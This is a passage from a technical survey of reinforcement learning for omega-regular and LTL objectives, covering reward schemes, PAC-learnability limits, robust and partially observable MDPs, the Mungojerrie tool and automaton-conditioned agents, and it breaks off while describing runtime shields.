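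Average reward usually favours frequent successes over guaranteed ones, but this does no harm for absolute liveness goals in a communicating environment. The best satisfaction probability is then always 0 or 1, because the agent can reach any good component with certainty. If the goal is achievable, any positional policy with the best average reward settles in components that contain accepting transitions, so it succeeds with probability 1.

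The penalty must be large enough that resetting forever is not worthwhile. If every positional policy that keeps resetting does so at least once in 100 steps on average, any $c$ below $-100$ is enough. In an unknown environment, the designer has to guess this bound. The guarantee also covers only positional policies on the product. For the objective "home from some point on", a robot could stay home for one step, leave and reset, then stay for two steps, leave and reset, and keep lengthening its stays. Its average reward would be as high as that of a robot that never leaves, but it would fail the objective because it never stops leaving.

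The learning algorithm is Differential Q-learning, which has no discount factor. It keeps an estimate $\bar r$ of the average reward and corrects its estimate for action $a$ in state $s$ in proportion to

$$r-\bar r+\max_b Q(s',b)-Q(s,a),$$

where $r$ is the reward and $s'$ is the next state. It adjusts $\bar r$ in the same direction.

Kazemi and colleagues compared the average-reward method with the reward for winning and the two-discount scheme in ten environments. They trained each method with 200 random combinations of settings per environment, running each combination for ten million steps without restarts. In many environments, the two older methods failed with every combination. The average-reward method found a policy with a satisfaction probability of 1 in every environment, but only with some combinations.

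The older methods did much better when the researchers allowed them to restart and tuned all the settings by hand. The table gives average learning times in seconds for four of the environments. Only the average-reward method still learned without restarts.

| Environment | Product states | Average reward | Reward for winning | Two discounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| small frozen lake | 64 | 0.99 | 20.23 | 9.88 |
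| windy grid | 366 | 1.40 | 1.81 | 2.61 |
| double grid | 5,183 | 16.43 | 3.45 | 3.09 |
| ring of four | 15,426 | 6.08 | 3.94 | 2.33 |

The average-reward method was the fastest in only three of the ten environments and tied in one, so its speed is not a reason to prefer it where restarts are possible.

### Adding a second objective

Many policies may meet a goal equally well, and some may use fewer resources or take less time. Under a lexicographic objective, the agent should find the policy with the highest reward among those most likely to meet the goal.

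*Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) combines an omega-regular goal with a discounted reward. In its example, a robot patrols the four corner rooms of an office, but a loose wire blocks the short route. The robot can take the long route or try to repair the wire, with a 1 in 5 chance of breaking down permanently. If each completed round earns a reward, the time saved makes the repair worth the risk, but the robot has to take the long route if patrolling forever takes priority.

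An omega-regular reward machine is a Büchi automaton with rewards on its transitions. To learn from it, Hahn and colleagues split each run into two phases. In the first phase, the agent collects the ordinary reward without discounting. If the discount factor is $\lambda$, the phase ends with probability $1-\lambda$ at every step, which gives the same expected total as discounting. In the second phase, the agent plays the Büchi lottery for a prize $f$. The best total is then close to

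$$f\cdot(\text{best satisfaction probability})+(\text{best discounted reward among policies that reach it}).$$

The prize $f$ must be large enough that no ordinary reward can make up for a lower chance of success. If the discounted ordinary rewards of two policies can differ by at most 100, and every inferior policy lowers the chance of winning the prize by at least 0.2, any $f$ above 500 is enough. Because the second phase can begin at any step, the agent also has to preserve its chance of success while it collects the ordinary reward.

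An optimal policy may not exist. Suppose a robot earns 1 for every step at home and nothing elsewhere, but must visit the station infinitely often. It can always earn slightly more by postponing its first trip. The method therefore aims for a nearly optimal policy. The robot follows the first-phase policy until the remaining discounted reward is negligible, then switches to the second-phase policy. With $\lambda=0.99$ and rewards of at most 1, less than 0.01 of the discounted reward remains after 917 steps.

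In nine tests with up to 1,254 product states, Q-learning took between 0.3 and 165 seconds. The learned values matched the exact values that Hahn and colleagues had computed by linear programming.

With a discounted reward, the agent can collect almost all of its reward and then pursue the goal, but with an average reward it has to keep alternating between the two. Kazemi and colleagues handle this with one extra bit. While the bit is 0, the agent receives the ordinary reward, and at every step the bit changes to 1 with a small probability $\beta$. While the bit is 1, the agent receives a penalty at every step until it takes an accepting transition, which resets the bit to 0. The agent can also reset the bit by taking a large penalty. The method has the same restrictions as before.

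If $\beta$ is small enough and the penalty for resets is large enough, the learned policy has the highest satisfaction probability, and its average reward is as close to the optimum as the designer wants. Reaching the optimum exactly can require increasingly rare visits. Kazemi and colleagues obtain such a policy by gradually lowering $\beta$ to zero after training.

The experiments covered seven environments with up to 896 product states. In all of them, the learned policies met the goal with probability 1 after at most two seconds of training. In one environment, a policy can achieve the optimal average of 1 only by making the visits that the goal requires less and less often, and the learned policy reached 0.999. In the other six, the learned policies fell short of the optimal average by at most 0.1.

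## What can be guaranteed about learning such a goal?

The robot in the earlier example starts in B and reaches the station A either directly or by a detour through C. It can meet the even-visit requirement with certainty by taking the detour once and going direct every time after that. If the floor is slippery, the robot slides into the detour with probability $e$ whenever it chooses "direct".

The best satisfaction probability is 1 if $e=0$ and 0 for every $e>0$, however small. After an even visit, the robot is back in B at an odd step. From there, the detour leads to an odd visit, and so does the direct route if the robot slips. The next visit is therefore odd with probability at least $e$ under any policy, which means that odd visits recur forever with probability 1.

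The reward for winning, which ends the run in a win with probability $1-z$ at each accepting transition, changes much more gradually. Suppose the robot commits at step 0 and keeps the policy that was optimal without slips. Its first visit, at step 2, is certain to be even. Let $w$ be the probability that this visit or a later one wins. Each even visit wins with probability $1-z$. If it does not, the robot faces the same situation at the next visit, provided that it does not slip on the way. A slip sends the automaton to its trap. Therefore

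$$w=(1-z)+z(1-e)\,w,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w=\frac{1-z}{1-z+ze}.$$

| Slip probability $e$ | Satisfaction probability | Score, $z=0.99$ | Score, $z=0.99999$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.00001 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.50 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.01 |

A wrong score does no harm here, because with slips every policy fails, but it does harm if the robot has an alternative. Suppose that at step 0 the robot can also jump into a chute, which leads with probability 1/2 to a second building where it can visit a station at every even step, and otherwise to a pit. If the robot can slip at all, the chute is the better choice. The slippery route still gets the higher reward as long as $w$ is above 1/2, or equivalently $z<1/(1+e)$. For $e=0.001$, the designer needs a $z$ above 0.999, and for smaller $e$ a higher one.

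Practice runs may not reveal the problem. With $e=0.001$, the robot has a 37% chance of making 1,000 direct trips without a single slip.

### Probably approximately correct learning

A common standard for learning algorithms is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. The user chooses an error $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$. After observing $N$ transitions, the algorithm must, with probability at least $1-\delta$, return a policy whose satisfaction probability is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. $N$ may grow polynomially with $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions, but it must not depend on anything else about the environment. Some algorithms for discounted reward meet this standard.

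Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that an LTL goal is PAC-learnable if and only if there is a finite horizon $H$ such that the first $H$ label sets of any trace determine whether the trace meets the goal. Even "eventually reach $h$" and "never enter $q$" are therefore not PAC-learnable.

The positive half of the theorem holds because a goal with a finite horizon reduces to a reward over finitely many steps, for which PAC algorithms exist. With a deadline, the slippery floor is a less serious problem, because slips too rare to show up in training are also unlikely to affect the outcome. For example, if the robot only has to avoid odd visits during the first 100 steps, the old policy succeeds with probability 0.95 at $e=0.001$.

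The negative result uses two environments. In both, the agent starts in a state $g$ with two actions, and the goal is to reach $h$. In the first environment, action 1 leads to $h$ with probability $p$, action 2 leads to a dead end $q$ with probability $p$, and both actions otherwise leave the agent in $g$. The second environment swaps the two actions. In either environment, an agent that always chooses the right action reaches $h$ with probability 1.

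1. Until the learner sees a departure from $g$, its data look the same in both environments.
2. For any policy, the probabilities of reaching $h$ in the two environments add up to 1. If $\varepsilon$ is below 1/2, no policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in both.
3. A learner that has seen no departure therefore fails with probability at least 1/2 in one of the two.
4. The learner sees no departure in $N$ samples with probability at least $(1-p)^N$, so $\tfrac12(1-p)^N$ must be at most $\delta$.

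This gives

$$N\;\ge\;\frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

For $\delta=0.1$, the learner needs at least 161 samples if $p=0.01$ and about 1.6 million if $p=10^{-6}$. No single number of samples $N$ is enough for every $p$. The bound also applies to a learner with a simulator that lets it try any action in any state.

For other goals, Yang and colleagues replace the three states with loops and chains of labelled states. They look for a finite sequence that meets the goal if it repeats forever, and a fixed ending that violates the goal however many repetitions come before it. The agent cycles through the sequence in place of $g$. One exit lets the repetition continue forever, and the other leads to the fixed ending. For some goals, success and failure swap roles.

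To prove that such sequences exist, Yang and colleagues search the goal's deterministic Rabin automaton for an accepting cycle that can reach a rejecting one, or a rejecting cycle that can reach an accepting one. Every omega-regular goal has a deterministic Rabin automaton, so the argument also applies to omega-regular goals that LTL cannot express. For the even-visit requirement, the repeated sequence is $\{p\}\,\emptyset$ and the bad ending has no more visits. For "the station at every even step", the repeated sequence is $\{p\}$ and the bad ending starts with two steps without a visit, one of which must be even.

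No goal outside LTL is PAC-learnable, because every such goal needs an unbounded horizon. If a finite horizon were enough to decide the goal, LTL could express it by listing the acceptable beginnings with nested "next" operators.

Yang and colleagues also ran existing algorithms, including those of Sadigh, Hahn and Bozkurt and their colleagues, on the pair of environments above and on a task adapted from Sadigh's paper. In the first test they varied $p$ from 0.1 to 0.001 and the number of samples from 10 to 100,000. With the two-discount reward, the probability of learning a policy within 0.1 of the best rose from 0 to 1 for every $p$ as the number of samples increased. But the number of samples needed to reach a probability of 0.9 grew steeply as $p$ fell, and a user who does not know $p$ cannot tell when to stop. The other algorithms behaved similarly.

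### Why no fixed discounted reward works everywhere

Alur and colleagues proved a weaker version of this theorem at about the same time, in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*. According to *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (Chang and Bansal, 2026), Alur and colleagues also ruled out a way around the theorem by showing that no translation of "reach the target" into discounted reward preserves optimal policies in every environment.

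In the example of the robot with the chute, no fixed choice of rewards on the product and discount factor below 1 is right for every $e$. If the choice is right for $e=0$, the route through A must score strictly higher than the chute. A policy's discounted reward changes continuously with $e$, so the route through A still scores higher when $e$ is positive but small enough. At those values, its satisfaction probability is 0, while the chute's is 1/2.

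This is consistent with the faithful rewards of the earlier sections, because no single value of $z$ or $\gamma$ works in every environment. Average reward, which Le and colleagues use, avoids the obstacle because it can change discontinuously, as the satisfaction probability does.

### Guarantees from a bound on the recurrence time

A learner can give PAC guarantees if it knows more about the environment. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, introduced a measure of how many initial steps of a run are needed to reveal its long-run behaviour.

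Once the agent fixes a positional policy on the product, its run eventually enters a set of states, never leaves it, and keeps returning to every state in it. The *$\varepsilon$-recurrence time* of the policy is the smallest $T$ such that, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, a run of length $T$ visits every state of such a set twice. The recurrence time of the environment is the largest $\varepsilon$-recurrence time of any positional policy.

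For the robot without slips, it is 12 steps. With $e=0.001$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, it is about 13,400, because the slowest policy always chooses "direct" and needs four slips before it has visited all six product states twice.

If the designer knows only the smallest positive transition probability $p_{\min}$, the recurrence time satisfies

$$T\;\le\;2|S|\,\frac{\log(\varepsilon/2)}{\log\!\big(1-p_{\min}^{|S|}\big)}.$$

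This bound can be extremely loose. For the slipping robot it gives about $3.6\times10^{19}$ steps.

The algorithm of Perez and colleagues, called ω-PAC, takes $T$ as an input and builds a model of the environment:

1. It treats a pair of state and action as known after $k$ samples. Until then, it assumes that the pair leads to certain success.
2. It computes an optimal positional policy in this optimistic model.
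3. It follows the policy for $T$ steps from the start state and updates the model.
4. It stops when the policy can reach only known pairs within $T$ steps.

The optimism makes the agent explore, because every unknown pair looks attractive. The number $k$ is large enough to estimate every known transition probability to within $\varepsilon/(|S|T)$. Over $T$ steps these errors add up to at most $\varepsilon$, and $T$ steps are very probably enough to tell where the run will stay. Perez and colleagues conclude that the satisfaction probability of any positional policy differs by at most $3\varepsilon$ between the model and the real environment. Applying this bound twice, they prove that the final policy's satisfaction probability is within $6\varepsilon$ of the best with probability at least $1-\delta$.

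The theorem covers all omega-regular goals, including those outside LTL. It also allows Rabin automata. These cannot provide a faithful reward in general, but the algorithm does not need a reward because it plans with a model.

In one experiment, an agent in a small grid had to visit two cells infinitely often and avoid a trap. The product had only 12 states and four actions, but with $T=19$, $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.1$, the formula for $k$ requires about 71 million samples of each state-action pair. The algorithm took about 40 minutes and found an optimal policy in every run that Perez and colleagues observed. In a second experiment, on a chain of eight states, a much smaller $k$ was usually enough. The guarantee is therefore very conservative, at least in environments this small.

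Perez and colleagues also show that, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, the agent follows policies more than $9\varepsilon$ below the best for at most about $|S|^3|A|T^3/\varepsilon^4$ steps, up to logarithmic factors. Over $M$ attempts of $T$ steps each, the *regret*, which is the total shortfall of the policies used during training compared with the best policy, is therefore at most about $c/\varepsilon^4+9\varepsilon M$, where $c$ depends on the environment. A learner that chooses $\varepsilon$ close to $M^{-1/5}$ keeps both terms at about $M^{4/5}$, so its average shortfall per attempt tends to 0 as $M$ grows. The learner still has to know the recurrence time.

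### How many samples are necessary?

Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, found almost exactly how many samples a learner needs when its goal is to visit a target infinitely often, subject to a constraint. For example, a robot may have to maximise the probability that it services some locations infinitely often, while keeping the probability that it returns to its charger infinitely often above a given level.

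Under this constraint, memoryless policies may not be optimal. Suppose a robot can stay put or make a leap that leads to its target or into a pit with equal probability, and it must avoid the pit with probability at least 0.9. Its best option is to leap with an overall probability of 0.2. A memoryless policy cannot do this, because any fixed nonzero chance of leaping at each step makes an eventual leap certain. The robot can instead toss a biased coin once at the start to decide whether to leap or stay forever. Wagner and colleagues prove that choosing once between two memoryless policies is always enough, though both policies may have to randomise.

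Up to logarithmic factors, their algorithm needs

$$\frac1p+\frac{B}{\varepsilon^2}$$

samples of each pair of state and action. Here $B$ bounds the expected time until a run settles into its recurrent states, and $p$ is a lower bound on the positive transition probabilities inside the largest end components. The algorithm first uses the samples to see which transitions are possible. It then merges each of the largest end components into a single state with an extra action, "stay here forever". What remains is the problem of reaching the right component.

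They also prove that no algorithm can do much better. In their example, one action gives lasting success with probability 1/2. Another relies on a transition of probability $\beta$. It fails if $\beta=0$, but if $\beta$ is positive, the agent can keep trying and succeeds with probability 1. The chance of success jumps at probability 0, as in the robot's case, although here the rare event helps instead of hurting. Every run settles within two steps for every $\beta$, so a small $B$ cannot replace knowledge of $p$.

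A committed robot on the slippery floor takes about 2,000 steps on average to fall into the trap when $e=0.001$. So $B$ is at least 2,000, and $B/\varepsilon^2$ is at least 200,000 for $\varepsilon=0.1$. The algorithm assumes a simulator that can sample any state on demand, whereas the ω-PAC agent has to reach each state by taking actions, so the two bounds are not directly comparable.

A good-for-MDPs Büchi automaton turns a single omega-regular goal into a recurrence goal on the product of the MDP and the automaton. Wagner and colleagues leave the constrained problem for general omega-regular goals to future work.

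### Guarantees in the limit

A learner can approach the best policy in the limit without being given $B$ or $p$. Wagner and colleagues run their algorithm repeatedly, with more samples each time. With $N$ samples per pair, they set $B=N^{1/4}$ and $\varepsilon=N^{-1/4}$. The assumed $B$ is eventually large enough, and the failure probabilities then shrink so fast that only finitely many rounds fail. As with the method of Le and colleagues, the learner cannot detect when it has reached that point.

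Methods of this kind estimate a model of the environment, which can take memory proportional to $|S|^2|A|$. Chang and Bansal give a form of Q-learning that stores only one value estimate and one counter for each state-action pair. It fixes the value at 1 in target states and 0 in all other terminal states, and moves each remaining estimate towards the best estimate in the next state, without discounting. They prove that the estimates converge to the true reachability probabilities with probability 1 if no end component contains a non-terminal state.

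This condition means that every run ends, whatever the agent does. Let $h(s,a)$ be the longest expected time to the end after action $a$ in state $s$, let $h_{\max}$ be its largest value, and measure each estimate's error as a fraction of $h(s,a)$. An exact update replaces the error at $(s,a)$ with an average over the next states, where the expected remaining time is at most $h(s,a)-1$. The update therefore multiplies the largest relative error by at most $1-1/h_{\max}$. This shrinks the error as a discount factor would, and the learner does not need to know $h$.

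Chang and Bansal report that a variant that makes its updates from the end of each episode to the start needed orders of magnitude fewer samples than the best model-based method on a standard set of verification benchmarks.

The condition is restrictive for omega-regular goals because most places where an agent can meet an endless goal are end components, including the robot's loop between B and the station. One can merge each end component into a single state, but the learner must first find the end components. On the slippery floor, the good loop is an end component only if $e$ is exactly 0, so merging has the same difficulty as before.

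### Learning with a belief about the probabilities

A Bayesian learner keeps a belief, which is a probability distribution over possible environments, and updates it after every step. Hau and Abate combine this belief with a limit-deterministic automaton. Their algorithm simulates possible futures from the current belief, environment state and automaton state, and chooses the action that looks best.

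Hau and Abate tested a model-based method on a slippery grid with 100 cells. It learned to visit three places in order after 75 episodes, compared with 125 for a model-free method, and both reached a satisfaction probability above 99%. When the task was to visit two places infinitely often, the model-based method completed an average of 4.5 rounds per test run, compared with 3.9 for the model-free method. Removing the automaton state from the simulations reduced success on the three-place task to 8%. Hau and Abate also tested a cautious version that looks one step ahead and avoids actions that seem too risky. It broke the rules about 19 times in 40 training episodes, compared with 22 for the version without this check.

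These results are encouraging for small tasks, but they include no theorem about the satisfaction probability. The test for the endless task also counts completed rounds, so it measures frequency rather than that probability.

Giving the robot a belief about $e$ does not remove the jump at $e=0$. Suppose the robot starts with a uniform belief and makes 1,000 direct trips without slipping. Its expected slip probability falls to 1/1,002, but it still assigns probability 0 to $e=0$. Under this belief, it will fail the even-visit requirement with certainty, and no number of trips without slipping can change that. Hau and Abate's planner avoids this problem because it discounts rewards and simulates only a limited number of steps.

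### Planning for the worst case

In a robust MDP, the agent knows a set of possible distributions for each action instead of a single one. After every action, an adversarial environment picks a distribution from the set, and the agent maximises the worst-case probability of satisfying the objective.

Asadi and colleagues' algorithm for success with probability 1 needs only yes-or-no answers about these sets. It checks whether the agent has an action that gives some chance of entering a certain region next, whatever the environment picks, and whether the environment can create such a chance, whatever the agent does. The sizes of the probabilities do not matter. If the robot knows only that $e$ lies between 0 and 0.001, the worst case is a nonzero chance of slipping, and the robot's guaranteed satisfaction probability is 0.

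The algorithm solved all 135 test instances, each within a minute. The instances were icy grids of up to 50 by 50 cells, where an agent had to alternate forever between resources on the left and right edges. A second version of the algorithm, with a better worst-case bound, solved 120 of the instances.

*Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* gives an algorithm that computes the exact worst-case probability when linear inequalities describe the uncertainty sets. The algorithm starts with any positional policy. It finds the end components in which the environment can make the largest priority odd under this policy, and uses linear programming to compute the environment's best chance of reaching one. It then improves the policy and repeats these steps until no improvement remains. The number of rounds could be exponential, but it was much smaller in the experiments.

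The usual alternative is to turn the robust MDP into a game in which an opponent picks one corner of each uncertainty set. When actions had many possible outcomes, the new algorithm handled much larger instances than the game approach, including inventory problems with about 1,200 states. With at most three outcomes per action, the game approach was about ten times as fast as the new algorithm.

How to learn the sets from samples remains open. Confidence intervals alone do not help with the slippery floor. After 1,000 trips without a slip, a 95% interval for $e$ runs from 0 to about 0.003, which still includes values that make failure certain. Ruling out slips requires knowing from another source that they are impossible.

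### When the agent cannot see the state

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent receives an observation instead of the state, so different states may look the same. Latha, Reji and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, prove that robust POMDPs are equivalent to games in which the players may have only partial information, so known results about such games carry over. The table shows how hard it is to decide whether the agent can succeed when the environment has full information.

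| Goal | Probability 1, agent sees the state | Probability 1, agent sees observations | Probability above a threshold, agent sees observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| never enter a state | linear time | exponential time | undecidable |
| reach a state | linear time | exponential time | undecidable |
| visit a state infinitely often | quadratic time | exponential time | undecidable |
| visit a state only finitely often | quadratic time | undecidable | undecidable |
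| any omega-regular goal | NP and coNP | undecidable | undecidable |

"Undecidable" means that no algorithm answers correctly for every robust POMDP, even when given a complete description. A learner that must discover the environment cannot do better. If the environment also has only partial information, it is unknown whether the two middle entries for reaching a state and visiting it infinitely often are decidable.

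The even-visit requirement is among the undecidable cases, because it can encode "visit a bad state only finitely often". The encoding replaces each step of the original problem with two steps. The first is always labeled $p$, and the second is labeled $p$ only if the state is bad. The robot therefore always makes infinitely many even visits, and it makes finitely many odd visits exactly when it visits bad states finitely often.

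Latha and colleagues show that the problem becomes decidable again, in exponential time, if the goal must hold on every possible run instead of with probability 1.

### Goals that must hold on every run

The two demands differ when success depends on chance. If a door opens with probability 1/2 at each attempt, a robot that keeps trying gets through with probability 1, but on one possible run the door never opens. A robot that must succeed on every run needs another way to the station.

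In 2018, Křetínský, Pérez and Raskin, in *Learning-Based Mean-Payoff Optimization in an Unknown MDP under Omega-Regular Constraints*, studied an agent that learns to earn a high average reward while meeting a parity condition. The agent knows which transitions are possible and a lower bound on their probabilities, but not the probabilities themselves, and it discovers the rewards as it acts. If the whole environment is one end component and some policy can meet the parity condition in the required sense, the agent has two options:

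- With finite memory, it can meet the parity condition with probability 1.
- With infinite memory, it can meet the condition on every run.

In both cases, its average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable under the constraint, with probability at least $1-\gamma$ for any $\gamma$ the designer chooses.

In one example, action $a$ keeps the parity condition satisfied, while action $b$ may yield more reward. The agent is given the rewards but not the transition probabilities, so it tries both actions many times to estimate them. If $b$ appears to yield more, the agent repeats a cycle of many $b$ steps followed by one $a$. Taking $a$ once per cycle satisfies the parity condition with probability 1 even if the estimates are wrong, and it lowers the average reward only slightly if the cycle is long.

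For a safety constraint, a designer can remove all unsafe actions before training and then use ordinary reinforcement learning. Křetínský and colleagues point out that this does not work for general parity conditions. No single step violates "visit the station infinitely often", so the agent has to keep returning to the goal while it learns. Kazemi and colleagues' 2025 method does not require knowing which transitions are possible, but it covers fewer goals and environments and guarantees success only with probability 1, not on every run.

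## What can current tools and deep learning agents handle?

Some tools, such as Mungojerrie, read an automaton directly, so users can already enter goals that LTL cannot express. Most deep learning agents that follow new instructions without retraining take an LTL formula. In several of them, however, the neural network receives only paths through an automaton as input, so these agents could probably also work with automata that don't come from LTL formulas.

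### Writing the automaton by hand

Mungojerrie takes two text files. One describes the environment in the language of PRISM, a program for analysing probabilistic models. The other describes the automaton in the Hanoi omega-automata (HOA) format. For the robot that goes from B to the station A either directly or through C, the environment file can be:

```
mdp
label "p" = x=0;
module robot
  x : [0..2] init 1;   // 0 is A, 1 is B, 2 is C
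  [direct] x=1 -> (x'=0);
  [detour] x=1 -> (x'=2);
  [go_on]  x=2 -> (x'=0);
  [back]   x=0 -> (x'=1);
endmodule
```

The parity automaton for the even-visit requirement looks like this in HOA:

```
HOA: v1
States: 2
Start: 0
AP: 1 "p"
Alias: @p 0
acc-name: parity max even 4
Acceptance: 4 Fin(3) & (Inf(2) | (Fin(1) & Inf(0)))
--BODY--
State: 0 "even"
[@p] 1 {2}
[!@p] 1 {1}
State: 1 "odd"
[@p] 0 {3}
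[!@p] 0 {1}
--END--
```

Each line below a state is a transition. It gives the condition on the label set, the number of the next state and, in braces, the priority. The acceptance line requires priority 3 to occur finitely often and priority 2 infinitely often. (Its last part concerns priority 0, which this automaton does not use.)

Hahn and colleagues require labels and priorities to be on the transitions, as they are here. Version 1.0 of the tool accepts Büchi, co-Büchi and parity conditions, and Rabin or Streett conditions with a single pair. A nondeterministic automaton must have a Büchi condition.

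The tool then works as follows.

1. It reads both files.
2. During learning, it computes rewards by whichever scheme the user has chosen. The learner can use Q-learning, Double Q-learning or a related method called Sarsa(λ).
3. After learning, it fixes the learned policy and passes the resulting Markov chain to a model checker, which calculates the exact satisfaction probability.

The last step shows whether the learner has found a good policy. In one example, a gambler starts with 5 units, makes fair bets, and wants to reach 7. The gambler must quit the second time their holdings fall to 1 unit. The learned policy never lets them fall to 1 unit and succeeds with probability 5/7, which is the best possible for fair bets even without the quitting rule.

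Mungojerrie handles only finite sets of states and actions, so it cannot train a robot with continuous sensor readings. That requires a neural network.

### Agents that follow new instructions

A network trained for one automaton can learn what each of the automaton's states means. A new goal gives a different automaton, in which "state 3" means something else. An agent that follows new instructions therefore needs a description of what remains to be done.

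*DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) represents the remaining task as a sequence of subgoals. Given a new formula, the agent translates it into a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton and searches for paths from the current automaton state to an accepting cycle. Each step of a path becomes a pair of sets, one containing the label sets that move the automaton along the path and the other containing those that would move it elsewhere. For "visit blue and green again and again, and never yellow", the agent must reach blue while avoiding yellow, then reach green while avoiding yellow, and so on.

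One network estimates how well the agent can carry out each sequence from its current position. A second network chooses actions to carry out the best sequence until the automaton changes state, and then the agent searches again. The agent trains on random sequences rather than formulas.

The training objective discounts every step, so it favours policies that satisfy the specification quickly, which may lower the probability of satisfying it at all. Jackermeier and Abate chose this deliberately and note that their method also works with discounting only at accepting states.

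*Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) keeps the paths but describes each step with a short Boolean formula. For example, "$a$ and not $c$" replaces a list of four label sets. The network can then use what it learned separately about $a$ and $b$ when it has to achieve both. The agent, StructLTL, trains on random sequences of at most two subgoals. It receives a reward of 1 for completing a sequence and −1 for doing something the current step forbids.

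StructLTL was tested in a world of coloured zones and in a warehouse where a robot moves crates and vases. The table gives the average success rate for each group of tasks.

| Tasks | DeepLTL | StructLTL |
|---|---|---|
| eight finite tasks among coloured zones | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| ten finite tasks in the warehouse | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| six warehouse tasks combining more labels than in training | 0.41 | 0.92 |

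On 16 of 18 endless tasks, StructLTL completed more accepting cycles in 1,000 steps than any other agent tested. These counts measure how often an agent completed a cycle, not the probability that it would keep doing so forever.

*PlatoLTL* extends agents such as StructLTL by adding numerical parameters to the labels, so that an instruction can include coordinates, as in "hold the cube at this point". In its main experiments, the network receives the same kind of path, with the coordinates as part of each subgoal.

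### Would these agents accept the even-visit automaton?

None of the three papers tests a goal outside LTL. Their methods suggest that a designer could still specify such a goal by supplying a suitable automaton instead of a formula, because the search needs only an automaton and the networks need only paths.

Goals that depend on counting visits should work well. Suppose a robot must keep returning to a station and inspect it on every odd-numbered visit. The automaton can stay in the same state until the robot arrives, so the path consists of ordinary subgoals: reach the station and inspect it, reach the station again, and repeat.

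Goals that count steps are harder because their automaton changes state at every step, even while the robot is still travelling. The search closes a cycle as soon as a state repeats, so it finds only short cycles. Once the agent has committed to no more odd visits, the only accepting cycle it finds is a visit at an even step followed by an odd step without a visit. The agent is therefore instructed to visit at every even step, which is stricter than the even-visit requirement. In the four-room building, only the short cut is fast enough to follow this instruction, and a robot that always takes it ends in the stairwell with probability 1.

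A label *clock* that holds at even steps would solve the problem. The automaton could then wait for a step with both *clock* and $p$, while the agent avoids steps with $p$ but not *clock*. The label would have to be present during training, because the networks learn a representation for each label.

### An agent that needs the formula

*Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) uses a translation that describes each automaton state with two LTL formulas. The first is the condition that the rest of the trace must satisfy. The second tracks progress within a requirement that must recur, and resets whenever the agent completes that requirement.

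The network receives numbers computed from these formulas. One, "trueness", is the share of truth assignments that satisfy a formula when its temporal parts are treated as independent variables. For "reach red, and eventually stay in yellow", both parts must be true, so the trueness is 1/4. After the agent has reached red, only the second part remains and the trueness rises to 1/2. These values give the network a signal that reaching red would be progress. Other numbers show which labels will matter afterwards. The agent, SemLTL, trains on random LTL formulas of increasing difficulty.

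This method cannot use the even-visit automaton as it stands, because the start state's label would have to be an LTL formula for the whole requirement, and no such formula exists.

All these agents use Büchi automata. Abate and colleagues call rewards from parity automata impractical, but the priority tracker learned faster than a Büchi automaton on some of the small problems described earlier.

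### Agents that receive the whole automaton

In *Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Yalcinkaya, Lauffer and colleagues (2025) use automata directly, without formulas. A graph neural network turns the automaton into a vector, called an embedding, which the policy network receives along with the environment's state.

Their automata read finite traces, and success and failure are both permanent. They therefore cannot express the even-visit requirement, because no finite run can show whether it is met. They can express some goals outside LTL, such as "visit the station at some odd step". The automaton for this goal has three states, "even", "odd" and "done". It alternates between the first two and moves to "done" if the agent visits the station while it is in "odd".

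For the embedding to be useful, automata for different tasks must have different vectors. Yalcinkaya and colleagues define a distance between two automata $A$ and $B$:

$$d(A,B)=\max_a\Big(|r_A(a)-r_B(a)|+\gamma\,d(A_a,B_a)\Big).$$

Here $A_a$ is the task that remains after $A$ reads the label set $a$, and $r_A(a)$ is 1 for success, −1 for failure and 0 if the task is still open. The distance between two automata is 0 if they encode the same task and positive otherwise, because some sequence of label sets then distinguishes them. For example, "visit at some odd step" and "visit at some step after step 0" first differ if the first visit is at step 2.

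One network is trained to find label sets that expose differences between automata, while the embedding network is trained to make the distances between its vectors match $d$. Yalcinkaya and colleagues prove that at the optimum of this training, two automata have the same vector exactly when they represent the same task, so a policy loses nothing by receiving only the vectors. The proof assumes that the network is large enough and that training reaches the optimum, but their learning algorithm does not guarantee that it will reach it.

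They trained the network on automata with up to 10 states and tested it on automata with up to 20. In the test sample, it never gave two different tasks the same vector. In a separate test on tasks with three to six states, policies learned better with these embeddings than with the group's earlier ones. The tests used reach-and-avoid tasks and variations on them, so they don't show how well a policy would learn to count steps.

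Yalcinkaya and colleagues also prove that the problem of learning for all the automata in a finite collection is PAC-learnable. This does not contradict the impossibility theorem for LTL goals, because their result concerns discounted reward, which gives little weight to events in the distant future. Their PAC bound grows with the number of automata in the collection, and that number can be enormous.

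### Correcting a trained policy while it runs

A shield is a program that changes a policy's actions when they would break a requirement. Most shields enforce safety by blocking dangerous actions, which is not enough for a requirement such as "visit the station infinitely often".

Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, present shields for all omega-regular requirements. They first compute a parity game from the possible transitions of the environment and the parity automaton. The solution sorts some of the agent's choices into three groups:

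- actions that it must never take;
- actions that it must eventually stop taking;
- groups of actions from which it must keep choosing, if it keeps having the opportunity.

While the policy runs, the shield adjusts its action probabilities. If the policy chooses action $a$ with probability $\mu(a)$, the new weight is

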